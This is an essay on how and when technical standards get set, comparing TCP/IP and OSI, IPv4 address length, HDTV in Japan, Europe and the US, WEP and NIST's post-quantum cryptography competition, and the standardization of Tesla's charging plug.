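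TCP/IP was also partly an anticipatory standard. When the Defense Department published it in 1980, the ARPANET connected only a few hundred computers, and internet products had hardly any commercial market. The design had been tested in experiments for years, but adoption had barely begun. TCP/IP is therefore poor evidence for waiting until the market has settled, but better evidence for testing a design before requiring people to use it.

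TCP/IP's success does not show that OSI's protocols were technically inferior. The University of Cambridge's *OSI*, a short critique, argues that a program using OSI's datagram and transport protocols could be almost exactly as efficient as one using TCP/IP, and that some were. It also considers the OSI reference model a major success because engineers can use it to compare systems. Price, government support, delay and complexity all favoured TCP/IP at the same time, so one contest cannot show how much each mattered.

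Some OSI work is still in use, evidence that parts of an early standard can be valuable even when the system around them fails. X.509, first published in 1988 as part of the X.500 directory standards, defines certificates that link a cryptographic key to a name. Its designers expected people to use them with a worldwide electronic directory, which never developed as planned. Web browsers now use X.509 certificates to check that they have reached the right website. The IETF wrote its own profile of X.509 for the internet, which narrowed the options in the standard. Large internet providers also still use IS-IS, a protocol that OSI's designers developed to find routes through a network.

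### The address that was too short

The original internet protocol, now called IPv4, gives each address 32 bits. This allows about 4.3 billion (2³²) addresses, fewer than one for each person alive today. Cerf has said that he settled on this length in 1977 for what he thought was an experiment.

Longer addresses would have noticeably increased the load on the slow lines of the 1970s, and nobody expected to need the billions of extra addresses they would have provided. Each packet carries two addresses, so using IPv6's 128-bit addresses from the start would have added 24 bytes to every packet. A packet carrying a single keystroke during a remote login would have grown from 41 bytes to 65.

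By the early 1990s, the address shortage was foreseeable. *RFC 1287*, a 1991 report on the internet's future architecture, mentions a proposal to let TCP/IP "strangle in its success" and switch to OSI. Others wanted to repair the existing design. Some expected OSI to have similar problems, although its datagram protocol, CLNP, allowed addresses of up to 160 bits.

In 1992, several internet leaders recommended drawing on OSI's work to solve the internet's address shortage. Russell writes that hundreds of engineers objected at that July's IETF meeting and then removed their leaders, which he attributes to bias against OSI. Dave Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, disagrees. In a 2013 mailing-list post, he writes that CLNP, an OSI protocol, had a reasonable chance until the Internet Activities Board selected it before the engineers had finished evaluating it. He sees the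 revolt as more about the board's authority than about the protocol.

The engineers defined IPv6 in 1996, with far more addresses than anyone is likely to need. But a computer that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so a company that adopts IPv6 must keep IPv4 or pay for translation until nearly everyone else has switched. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address, also made the change easier to postpone, much as the converters do in the economic models.

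Adoption of IPv6 has been slow. Russell put it at about 1% of global internet traffic in 2013, 17 years after its definition. In 2025, somewhat less than half of Google's users connected over IPv6, by the company's own count. Because one figure measures traffic and the other measures users, they do not give an exact growth rate, but a large share of users still depended on IPv4 almost three decades after engineers had defined its replacement. IPv4 addresses have also become scarce enough that Amazon's cloud service began charging for public ones in February 2024, at half a cent an hour each, or about $44 a year.

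The ARPANET's switch in 1983 involved a few hundred computers and a single funder that could set a deadline. The internet had about a million computers by mid-1992 and later grew to billions, and no authority could turn off IPv4 for everyone. Switching to CLNP in 1992 would also have been difficult, but it would have affected far fewer users than the move to IPv6 eventually did.

The IETF's test, which required two independent programs to work together, would not have prevented the shortage of 32-bit addresses. Two programs using those addresses could have passed in 1980, because the limit became a problem only after the network had grown far beyond its original purpose.

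## High-definition television and the choice made before digital

The first designs for high-definition television (HDTV) became outdated much faster than the internet's 32-bit addresses, which were in use for most of a decade before engineers worried seriously about running out. In the 1980s, Japan and Europe each committed to a system with analogue transmission, and by 1993 digital designs had surpassed both. The United States started later, took longer to choose, and adopted a digital standard.

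HDTV roughly doubles the detail of older television in each direction and widens the screen from 4:3 to 16:9. *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) compared the Japanese, European and American programmes while all three were still running. Most of the Japanese and European figures below come from that paper, and most of the American ones come from the FCC Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service's *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995).

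| | Japan | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | MUSE, which carried the HiVision service | HD-MAC | ATSC |
| Who chose | NHK, the public broadcaster, with government support | Manufacturers, backed by the European Community | The FCC, on the advice of an industry committee |
| When | Research from the late 1960s, demonstration service in 1989 | Development from 1986, directive in 1992 | Contest from 1987, recommendation in 1995 |
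| Evidence | NHK's own trials, from 1979 | A joint research project on one design | Laboratory and field tests of rival prototypes |
| Money | About $150 million from NHK, and perhaps $1.3 billion including related work by firms and government | $180 million in Community funding at the start | No federal money for the committee, and over $22 million in private money for the main test centre |
| Result | Eight hours of broadcasts a day from November 1991, with very expensive sets | Abandoned in 1993 | Digital HDTV broadcasts from 1998 |

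These sums are not directly comparable. Japan's larger figure includes company spending. Europe's eventual bill was much higher than the initial funding. The European Policy Forum, a cross-party group, estimated that it came to more than 625 million ecus (£496 million) in taxpayers' money, The Independent reported. The American figure omits the most valuable public contribution, which was spectrum. The FCC planned to give each existing station a free second channel so that it could broadcast in both formats until viewers had replaced their sets. Farrell and Shapiro roughly estimated from the prices of mobile phone licences that one such channel in Los Angeles was worth $400 million.

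### Why digital transmission seemed out of reach

An analogue signal varies continuously with the brightness and colour of the picture, while a digital signal describes the picture in numbers. HDTV with 1,920 by 1,080 dots, 24 bits for each dot and 30 pictures a second produces about 1.5 billion bits a second. The American system eventually had room for about 20 million, so its designers had to shrink the data by a factor of about 75.

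They could do this because most television pictures are almost identical to the ones before them. The transmitter can send only the changes, and when the camera pans, it can send the movement instead of every dot. It can also leave out detail the eye does not notice in a moving object. But the receiver then has to rebuild each picture from these instructions in a fraction of a second, which takes fast chips and memory at a price households will pay.

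The remaining 20 million bits also had to fit into a 6 MHz American television channel. *Digital television and HDTV in America* (Flaherty, 1994) explains how the winning method, 8-VSB, made them fit. Sending one bit at a time would have taken a little over 10 MHz, even after engineers had removed the redundant half of the signal. Sending two bits at once, as one of four signal levels, halved this to about 5 MHz. The final version used eight levels, and the extra levels helped the receiver correct errors.

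When work on HD-MAC began in the mid-1980s, digital video at the bit rates available to broadcasters was "just a dream", according to *Satellites, science and success* (Wood, 1995), an account from inside the European Broadcasting Union. Digital compression improved many times over during the five or so years it took to develop HD-MAC. Yet in early 1990, many American experts thought an all-digital system was still a decade away. That June, General Instrument, which made scrambling equipment for cable television, entered an all-digital system in the American contest. Within a year, every remaining competitor except NHK had an all-digital design. They could hardly have followed so quickly unless most of the necessary techniques were already within reach.

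MUSE and HD-MAC could not adopt this advance through an upgrade. Both used some digital processing, but they broadcast the picture itself as an analogue waveform. Their receivers were built to unpack that waveform and could not have decoded a stream of compressed bits. HD-MAC was also part of a European plan to move viewers first to D2-MAC, an intermediate system, and then to HD-MAC broadcasts that D2-MAC sets could also show. Those sets could not have shown a digital signal, so going digital meant giving up the whole plan.

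### Europe's missed chance to reconsider

Europe's commitment to HD-MAC came from manufacturers and governments rather than viewers, hardly any of whom had bought it. Wood recalls that a receiver would have required a large bank loan and had a dim screen. In 1986, European delegates blocked Japan's proposed world standard for HDTV production, and the Community then paid for a European alternative. Philips and Thomson planned to spend $3.8 billion on HDTV by 1995.

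In May 1992, almost two years after General Instrument's entry, the Community adopted a directive in support of the MAC systems. According to CORDIS, the European research information service, new widescreen sets had to include a D2-MAC decoder from January 1994. By May 1992, NHK was the only competitor in the American contest without an all-digital system, and some European satellite broadcasters were warning that HD-MAC would be out of date before its launch. Leonardo Chiariglione, who led the international MPEG group on video compression, writes that a European digital video project had won official backing in April 1991, despite resistance from some countries.

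EPTA's *High definition digital television*, a parliamentary technology assessment, still defended D2-MAC, partly as a way of "securing some return from the substantial investment already made". The argument was poor because Europe could not recover the money by broadcasting in a format few people wanted. The Commission changed its policy in 1993 (van Loon, 1996, *Directive on the use of standards for the transmission of television signals*).

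Choosing analogue in 1986 was a reasonable guess about a technology nobody could yet build, but requiring it in 1992 was much harder to defend. HD-MAC also lacked the support that GSM had from operators who had promised to build networks. Its steering committee at first included only manufacturers, and broadcasters saw little reason to pay for new equipment when so few viewers could afford a set.

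### How a digital system entered the American contest

The American contest began with 23 proposals, all of them analogue. In 1988, the committee decided to recommend only a system it had tested as working hardware. Mergers and withdrawals soon reduced the field to a handful. General Instrument submitted its digital design on 1 June 1990, which was four weeks before the deadline according to Flaherty, but the last day according to Farrell and Shapiro. The committee admitted it to the contest, although this meant rewriting many test procedures designed for analogue signals. By the committee's account, the change to digital delayed the work by at least two years.

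The laboratories simulated interference, including the noise from a vacuum cleaner motor, and ordinary viewers in Ottawa compared each system's pictures with a studio original. The labs tested one system at a time, which favoured those with later slots. Physics Today (1991) listed NHK's system for June 1991 and the last digital system for March 1992, so the digital system's designers had nine more months to work on it.

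In February 1993, a panel of experts eliminated NHK's entry, a narrower version of MUSE, because all four digital systems had done better, but it found that each digital system needed further work. The committee told the systems' owners to pay for another round of tests or combine their designs. The owners formed a consortium, the Grand Alliance, that May. The committee had good reasons to encourage the merger, since the systems were becoming more alike and retesting would have been slow and expensive. But the merger also ended the competition that had produced the systems. The committee tested the joint prototype in 1995 and recommended the resulting standard to the FCC in November.

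Politics also mattered. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported strong pressure on the FCC to pick an American system. Farrell and Shapiro write that Zenith, the last American television manufacturer, had apparently expected to win the contest because it was American.

### When to end a contest

Farrell and Shapiro compare three rules for ending such a contest. An authority can set a deadline and take the best system on that date, wait until one system has a clear lead, or take the first to reach a quality threshold. Suppose two systems score 60 and 58 in the first year, 75 and 73 in the second, and 90 and 88 in the third. An authority that insists on a lead of 10 points would not choose in any of the three years. A threshold of 70 ends the contest in the second year and gives up the 15 points the leading system would have gained in the third. A deadline in the third year gets the system that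 scores 90, but this depends on the authority having picked a good date.

The FCC set a deadline for the contest. The competitors learned from one another and improved together, so waiting for one to take a clear lead would probably have taken a long time. If the FCC had instead set a performance threshold that a good analogue system could meet, the contest might have ended before any digital system entered.

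Farrell and Shapiro's main worry was that the process would choose too expensive a system, because the laboratories could measure picture quality but not future manufacturing costs. Network effects make this worse. If a system is too expensive, fewer people buy sets, and broadcasters then have less reason to make programmes for everyone else. In their model, a small improvement in quality is worthwhile only if

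A + M × e × E > 0

where A is the value of the improvement to the average buyer minus its cost, and M is the same figure for the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy a set. The elasticity e measures how strongly sales respond to price, and E is the benefit that one more buyer brings to others, relative to the buyer's own benefit.

Suppose an improvement adds $30 to the cost of a set and is worth $35 to the average buyer but only $15 to the marginal one, so A is 5 and M is −15. If e is 2 and E is 0.3, the total is 5 + (2 × 0.3 × −15) = −4, and the improvement does more harm than good. Without network effects, E would be zero and the improvement would be worth making. A committee that considers only what the average viewer would like can therefore set the standard too high.

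### Foresight and luck

Some experts had recommended that the United States wait for digital television, but the FCC planned to choose a standard in 1993, and everyone expected the winner to be at least partly analogue. Foresight about digital television therefore does not explain why the United States waited.

Much of the earlier delay came from broadcasters. Local stations could not charge viewers more for a better picture, and by one early estimate HDTV transmission equipment would cost $38 million a station, when the median station sold for about $25 million. Stations as a group were better off if HDTV never arrived, though each might have adopted it to keep up with a competitor. According to Farrell and Shapiro, broadcasters asked the FCC to act in 1987 perhaps because the agency was considering giving unused television spectrum to mobile phones. The FCC then froze those plans and set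 up the committee.

Protecting broadcasters probably also pushed HDTV's developers towards digital, unintentionally. The FCC required HDTV to fit into an ordinary 6 MHz channel so that local stations could take part, whereas MUSE needed 9 MHz. Compression therefore became the main problem for every competitor. Farrell and Shapiro still thought the limit was a mistake, because it tied up valuable spectrum and left the system little room to grow.

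The timing of General Instrument's entry was luck, but the FCC deserves credit for a process that was open to outsiders and a committee willing to accept a long delay to test a better idea. Farrell and Shapiro argue that a centralized programme like Japan's or Europe's would never have picked General Instrument. They also acknowledge that the United States chose later, when the technology was better. It is impossible to tell from one contest how much of the result came from competition and how much from choosing later.

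Waiting also had a disadvantage, though it seems to have been small. Japan had a substantial daily service about seven years before American stations began regular HDTV broadcasts, but in early 1992 a set for ordinary households still cost about $8,000. Farrell and Shapiro suggested that a later choice could speed up adoption, because the standard could use cheaper technology. But they were cautious about demand and doubted that many Americans would have HDTV at home before 2000.

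Europe's mistake did less lasting damage than its cost suggests. After abandoning HD-MAC, European broadcasters and manufacturers wrote a digital satellite standard in about six months, although it was first used to carry more channels of ordinary quality. Philips and Thomson joined the Grand Alliance, and one observer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Europeans Still Grapple With Technology Policy* (1993) credited the European programme with giving companies the knowledge to compete there.

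The American committee soon faced the same choice over COFDM, a transmission method under development in Europe. COFDM spreads the data over many narrow carriers, so echoes from hills and buildings do less damage. A group of American companies proposed it as a replacement for 8-VSB. In 1995, the committee's experts found that the group's equipment was not ready for testing and that the group had not shown COFDM to be better in most markets. Europe adopted COFDM for its own terrestrial broadcasts. In 1999, Sinclair, an owner of American stations, petitioned the FCC to allow COFDM alongside 8-VSB, complaining that 8-VSB sets worked poorly with indoor aerials. The FCC refused, but the later American standard, ATSC 3.0, uses a closely related method.

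This shows how much depended on when an idea arrived. General Instrument had about 15 months to build working equipment between its entry and its scheduled test. In April 1994, Flaherty estimated that COFDM equipment for American channels would take 16 to 18 months, but the committee had approved 8-VSB two months earlier. None of this proves that the committee should have waited, since receivers for 8-VSB also improved and another delay would have held up the whole service.

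## WEP and post-quantum cryptography as security standards

Nobody can rank encryption methods by watching them work, whereas a laboratory could rank rival television systems by showing their pictures to viewers. A message looks the same to its owner whether or not an attacker can read it. A method's weakness appears only when somebody capable tries to break it. A security standard can therefore look sound when a committee adopts it and fail years later, even though neither its design nor its use has changed.

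The IETF's requirement for two independent programs that work together would not reveal a security weakness in an encryption standard, because two products that follow a flawed standard exactly will still exchange messages. Encryption also involves both safety and compatibility, since sender and receiver must use the same method. Network effects and switching costs therefore make a failed method hard to abandon.

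WEP, the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, got most of its scrutiny after people had bought products that used it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to attack the candidates for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, before choosing which to standardize.

### WEP and the equipment that outlived it

The IEEE, an engineering association whose committees write many computer standards, published the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. Radio signals pass through walls, so anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick them up. The standard therefore included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which the committee intended to make a wireless network about as private as a cabled one. It was meant to stop outsiders from reading traffic, altering it or joining the network. All the devices on a network shared one secret key.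 WEP protected messages only on the radio link.

Few cryptographers outside the committee seem to have examined WEP before its adoption. Three researchers pointed out some weaknesses in March 2000, and that October Jesse Walker of Intel sent the committee an analysis called "Unsafe at any key size". As the title implies, longer keys, a common remedy for weak encryption, would not help. Kargl's *Wireless (In-)Security* lists six more pieces of work between January and August 2001, ending with software that automated the attack.

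The January work came from Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner. Their paper *Intercepting Mobile Communications* traced the flaws to the misuse of cryptographic building blocks. WEP used a cipher that also protected web traffic at the time, but in a way that made supposedly fresh encryption repeat. Its check for altered messages could catch accidental errors but not deliberate changes. In *Security of the WEP algorithm*, they judged all their attacks practical with cheap, ordinary equipment and advised users not to rely on WEP.

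A competent outside reviewer could probably have found these flaws in 1997, because they violated principles that cryptographers already knew. One of the August 2001 attacks would have been harder to anticipate, because it depended on new research into the cipher. Early review would have found enough to reject WEP, though perhaps not everything wrong with it. Some tests of AI models have also looked sound until outsiders examined them.

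By 2001, many people owned Wi-Fi equipment whose chips could run WEP's cipher but had little processing power to spare for a better one. The committee therefore prepared two fixes. The first, TKIP, kept the old cipher, so manufacturers could supply it to many existing devices as a software update, but it changed the key for every packet and added a better check for tampering. The second used a stronger cipher, AES, which often required new hardware.

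The Wi-Fi Alliance, the manufacturers' trade association, began certifying products with the stopgap in 2003. The IEEE approved the full replacement in June 2004, and the Alliance made it compulsory for newly certified devices in March 2006, five years after Borisov and colleagues' warning.

The old chips also made the repair, TKIP, less secure because they could run only a weak check for tampering. The designers therefore added a safeguard that shut a network down for a minute if it detected two forged packets in quick succession. In 2008, researchers published a partial attack on TKIP.

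Some organizations kept using WEP for much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the retailer TJX was still converting its stores from WEP when intruders stole data on at least 45 million payment cards in 2005 and 2006. The card industry's security rules allowed existing WEP networks until the end of June 2010, more than nine years after the January 2001 attacks. The delay resembles other cases of lock-in, but much of the harm fell on third parties such as TJX's customers, who had no say in how its stores encrypted their data.

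### Starting before the threat exists

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a public network. It also provides digital signatures, which show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it. The usual methods depend on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve these problems quickly.

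Nobody had built a quantum computer able to break widely used public-key encryption when NIST asked for replacements in December 2016, and nobody had by October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Predictions of when one will arrive vary widely, and NIST reports that some people think it could take less than ten years.

NIST could not wait to see who was right, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A medical record that a hospital sends today may still be sensitive in 25 years, and a later standard cannot protect a copy that an attacker has already made.

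The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to change to new encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 25 years, the change takes ten years, and the quantum computer arrives in 30. The sum of x and y is 35, so records that hospitals send under the old encryption between years five and ten will be readable while they are still sensitive. To avoid this, the hospitals would have needed to start the change five years ago.

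Digital signatures are less urgent in this respect, since an attacker cannot use a future quantum computer to forge a signature today. But they also take years to replace, and some devices that rely on them stay in service for decades.

The standard was therefore early relative to the threat, but some of its mathematics was old. Cryptographers proposed the first encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes in 1978 and, soon afterwards, signatures built from hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. NIST could begin testing these ideas without a quantum computer because researchers could look for weaknesses on paper and on ordinary computers.

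### Eight years of public attack

Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, give the early history of the competition, and NIST's later announcements complete it:

| Date | Step | Number of methods |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST issues the call | |
| November 2017 | Submissions close | 82 submitted, 69 accepted the next month |
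| January 2019 | NIST chooses the second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | NIST chooses the third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST makes its first selections and opens a fourth round | 4 selected, 4 kept for study |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first final standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | NIST makes its fourth-round selection | 1 |

Each team had to submit a complete description of its method, and NIST posted the accepted submissions online. Outside researchers published attacks on some within weeks. Security was the most important criterion, followed by cost and performance. Between rounds, NIST let teams make minor changes but not redesign their methods, so most of the earlier analysis still applied to the revised versions.

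The finalists were the methods NIST thought most promising for general use and most likely to be ready soon after the third round. The alternates needed more study, performed less well, or offered a different mathematical basis in case the finalists failed.

One of the three standards published in August 2024, ML-KEM (previously called Kyber), lets two parties establish a secret key. The other two, ML-DSA (previously Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (previously SPHINCS+), are for signatures. The fourth method selected in 2022, the signature scheme Falcon, was not ready for publication with the others.

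### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of three signature finalists. It belonged to the multivariate family, whose security rests on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns. The cryptographer Ward Beullens weakened it with an improved attack in 2020. In February 2022, he published a much stronger attack that recovered a secret key for the smallest proposed version in about 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow's designers could have moved to larger keys, but the public keys were already about 160,000 bytes long. NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

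SIKE, a method for establishing keys, had advanced slightly less far. It was an alternate in the third round, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth. Its security depended on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and its small keys made it attractive. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack also broke the larger versions, so longer keys could not fix the problem. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) records that SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and recommended against using it.

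Neither attack required a quantum computer. If governments and companies had already adopted the methods, they would have replaced encryption that was still safe against existing machines with encryption that a laptop could break. They would then have had to replace that too, as Wi-Fi users did with WEP, and attackers could still have decrypted anything they had recorded in the meantime.

The attacks came before adoption, so the damage was mostly limited to the designers' work and some experiments. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had tested SIKE on real connections. They combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

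If NIST had chosen its standards in July 2020, when it named the finalists, it could easily have picked Rainbow, a signature method that failed 19 months later. The two additional years of study delayed the final standards but helped NIST avoid that mistake.

### What surviving review can show

Critics can reasonably object that the fact that ML-KEM has withstood attack so far may not mean much. SIKE had been open to public attack for more than four and a half years when Castryck and Decru's method broke it in an hour, and their method built on a theorem from 1997.

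Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* replies that the process worked well in SIKE's case. Researchers already had doubts about the extra information that SIKE revealed about its secret isogenies, and Castryck and Decru later exploited this information. Because of such doubts, NIST had deferred SIKE for further study instead of selecting it.

This is a good defence of NIST's decision on SIKE, but it does not cover Rainbow, which NIST had placed among the methods most likely to be ready. NIST had not rejected SIKE either, despite the doubts about it. Cloudflare also has an interest in people trusting the process, because it is deploying NIST's standards.

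Years of review make a fatal flaw less likely, though they do not prove that a method is secure. Suppose half of all submitted methods have a fatal flaw, and reviewers have a 40% chance each year of finding it. A flawed method then has about an 8% chance of surviving five years of review. About 7% of the surviving methods are flawed, down from 50% at the start.

If a method belongs to a little-known field and the yearly chance of finding an existing flaw is only 10%, about 37% of the methods that survive the same five years are flawed. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of the evidence it provides. The number of people with the right knowledge looking for flaws, and whether their attacks were making progress, also matter. Far fewer cryptographers worked on isogenies than on factoring, so five years without a known break were weaker evidence of security for SIKE than they would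 have been for a method based on factoring.

A successful attack on one scheme does not necessarily discredit its whole family. Rainbow was a more elaborate version of a 1999 method called UOV, which is still a candidate in a later NIST competition. So is SQIsign, which uses isogenies, as SIKE did, but does not reveal the information that made SIKE vulnerable. Cloudflare considers SQIsign's security more sound than that of some multivariate candidates, but warns that its rich mathematics gives attackers many places to look for weaknesses.

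### Backups from different families

NIST responded to this uncertainty by seeking methods that were unlikely to fail together. ML-KEM depends on lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. None of the fourth-round candidates used lattices. After SIKE was broken, the remaining candidates all relied on error-correcting codes, and NIST chose one of them, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

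NIST chose HQC over BIKE, a more compact design. At the lowest security level, an HQC public key and encrypted message together take up 6,746 bytes, compared with 3,114 for BIKE. But Alagic and colleagues had more confidence in HQC's security, and HQC was much faster at creating keys and decrypting.

Methods from different families are less likely to fail together. Suppose each of two methods has a 5% chance of failing in the next 20 years. The chance that both fail is 0.25% if the failures are independent, but close to 5% if one discovery would break both, in which case the second method adds almost no protection. In Choi's model, trying two technologies is similarly less worthwhile when their values are highly correlated.

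Two of the three signature schemes NIST first selected, ML-DSA and Falcon, use lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions. In 2022, NIST issued another call for signature schemes, partly to find more that did not depend on structured lattices.

If somebody breaks ML-KEM in 2032, the backup, HQC, can protect messages sent after the switch but not the ML-KEM traffic that attackers have already recorded. A hybrid, which combines two methods so that an attacker must break both, can protect recorded traffic even if one method is broken. NIST's guidance permits hybrids of conventional and post-quantum encryption, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* describes them as more conservative but more computationally demanding. For data that must stay secret for a long time, the extra computation is probably worthwhile while the post-quantum methods are still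 new.

### Retiring the old methods on a schedule

WEP's designers left no good way to replace it, so any repair had to work within the limits of the old chips. NIST now encourages organizations to build systems whose encryption they can change without interrupting service, an ability it calls crypto agility. But if a system still accepts an old method for compatibility, an attacker may be able to force a connection to use it. Replacing a method therefore also requires a date after which systems refuse the old one.

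NIST set such dates in the final version of its transition report in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030, which means organizations may keep using them only after assessing the risk. NIST's standards will prohibit them after 2035. The most sensitive US federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods for establishing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier deadline for keys makes sense because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

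NIST estimates that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. At that pace, the change that began with the August 2024 standards would finish between 2034 and 2044, so finishing by 2035 is ambitious. The government has estimated that the change will cost $7.1 billion for its own systems, excluding national security ones. NIST's dates do not bind most private companies, though many will have to follow them to sell to the government.

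Adoption has begun well where a few companies can update the software at both ends. By June 2026, ML-KEM already protected most of the traffic that Cloudflare handled. Signatures are harder, partly because the available methods are bulky. Cloudflare compares the sizes and speeds of many methods, including these:

| Method | Status in June 2026 | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time (ML-DSA = 1) |
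|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | In wide use, vulnerable to quantum computers | 32 | 64 | 0.15 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Standard | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Standard | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 |
| Falcon-512 | Selected, awaiting a draft standard | 897 | 666 | 3 |
| SQIsign I | Candidate | 65 | 148 | 300 |
| UOV Is | Candidate | 66,576 | 96 | 0.3 |

A public key and signature together take 96 bytes with Ed25519 and 3,732 with ML-DSA, almost 39 times as many. SQIsign would need only 213, but it signs slowly and is hard to implement safely. Choosing ML-DSA in 2022 therefore meant accepting larger keys and signatures than later methods may need.

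Waiting for the better methods would take too long. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine signature candidates, including SQIsign and UOV, to another round. *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (Smith, 2026) reports that this round should last about two years. The first post-quantum standards took 25 months to go from selection to publication. At the same pace, the new ones would appear in mid-2030, about a year and a half before the signature deadline for sensitive federal systems.

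Even that may be optimistic, judging by NIST's progress on the methods it has already chosen. In March 2025, NIST (2025) said it would release a draft of the Falcon standard shortly, and it planned to release a draft for HQC about a year later and the final version in 2027. Neither draft appears among the announcements in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, last updated on 27 October 2026. Falcon's signing procedure is hard to make both fast and resistant to attackers who time it, and researchers have continued to refine the method. More than four years after Falcon's selection, organizations that want a signature standard still have to use ML-DSA or SLH-DSA.

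## A car charging plug and an AI agent protocol, standardized after they had won

NIST could drop Rainbow from its competition because hardly anybody was using it. A standards committee has much less choice once a design has spread. When SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, published a document on Tesla's charging plug, rival carmakers had already promised to adopt the plug. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to other software, moved to a neutral foundation only after the largest AI companies supported it.

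The plug is the clearer example of responsive standardization. The AI company Anthropic published a specification for MCP on the day it released the protocol, when only a few companies had tried it. Shared control and most of the security rules came later.

### How Tesla's plug beat a formal standard

North America had a formal standard for charging electric cars long before Tesla's plug won. SAE International's *J1772_202401 SAE Electric Vehicle and Plug-in Hybrid Electric Vehicle Conductive Charge Coupler* (2024) revises a standard that SAE first issued in October 1996. Later versions added fast charging through the Combined Charging System (CCS), which puts two large direct-current pins below the older connector. Most carmakers adopted CCS, but Tesla had used its own smaller plug since 2012 and built a large network of fast chargers around it.

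In February 2023, the US government required CCS connectors on fast chargers built under a new funding programme, a rule discussed in Destination Charged's *Detachable charging cables part of SAE J3400 Recommended Practice* (2024). About three months later, Ford announced that its future electric cars would have Tesla's plug. General Motors followed in June, and most other large carmakers within a year. Like the American purchasing rule for OSI, the charger rule covered only part of the system, because it could not make carmakers keep the CCS inlet on their cars.

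The carmakers also wanted access to Tesla's charging network. Ford promised its customers access to more than 12,000 Tesla fast chargers, so its choice is only weak evidence that the plug itself was better. Convergence was quick partly because a few companies decided for all their future customers, whereas the users in Choi's model decide separately.

### What SAE could still change

SAE issued J3400, its document on the plug, in December 2023, about seven months after Ford's announcement. SAE International published the next version, *J3400_202409 North American Charging System (NACS) for Electric Vehicles* (2024), as a recommended practice on 30 September 2024, 16 months after the announcement. SAE could work quickly because its task force did not have to choose between rival designs. In *SAE Task Force Votes to Establish J3400 Standard as Recommended Practice* (2024), the Joint Office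 of Energy and Transportation, the federal office responsible for charging, describes J3400 as a response to the carmakers' decisions.

By then it was too late to change the shape of the plug. Even if SAE's engineers had designed a cheaper one, the first carmaker or charging company to adopt it would have found no compatible chargers or cars. A standards body can publish a better design, but it usually cannot pay for the first cars and chargers or order companies to build them.

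A standards body that acts after a design has won can still ratify it and document it well enough for other companies to build it. It can also fix the parts that manufacturers can change without making existing products useless. According to Charged EVs, J3400 added fast charging at 1,000 volts. At a current of 500 amperes, that delivers 500 kilowatts, twice as much as at 500 volts. The standard also covered the temperature of adapters, which add another set of contacts that can overheat, and the use of a car's battery to power a building or supply the grid.

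Another addition lets drivers carry their own cable for slower charging. A charging post then needs only a socket, and cars with different inlets can use it if their drivers bring the right cable. This would have been useful before the contest between plugs, and it will make any future change of plug easier.

Standards bodies have good reason to ratify a winner quickly. Tesla's plug had been in daily use for more than a decade, so engineers knew far more about it than they could have learned about a new design from laboratory tests. Publishing the standard also reduced Tesla's control. The Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2024) said that any supplier or manufacturer could use the design, and plug makers can now work from SAE's document instead of depending on Tesla to keep its own specification open.

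But most of that experience came from Tesla cars at Tesla chargers. In Mobility Engineering's *SAE J3400 Helps Define the Future of EV Charging in North America*, Rodney McGee, who chaired the task force, said he wanted more testing of different companies' products together before the recommended practice became a full standard. He said that ideally very few changes would be needed. An open plug also doesn't give other companies control over Tesla's charging network, including its prices and which cars may use it.

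### Adapters, old chargers and Europe

Drivers of existing CCS cars needed an adapter to use Tesla's chargers. General Motors sold one for $225, while Ford at first gave its adapter away. At $225 each, adapters for a million drivers would cost $225 million, whether the drivers or the carmakers paid.

Most CCS chargers remained usable. Cars with the new plug exchange data with fast chargers in much the same way as CCS cars, so an operator can often convert a charger by replacing the cable and connector. Drivers can also use an adapter. The total cost of conversion is hard to estimate because operators would have replaced some worn cables anyway. Owners of cars with CHAdeMO, an older Japanese fast-charging connector, are worse off because their adapters have to translate between two different methods of communication.

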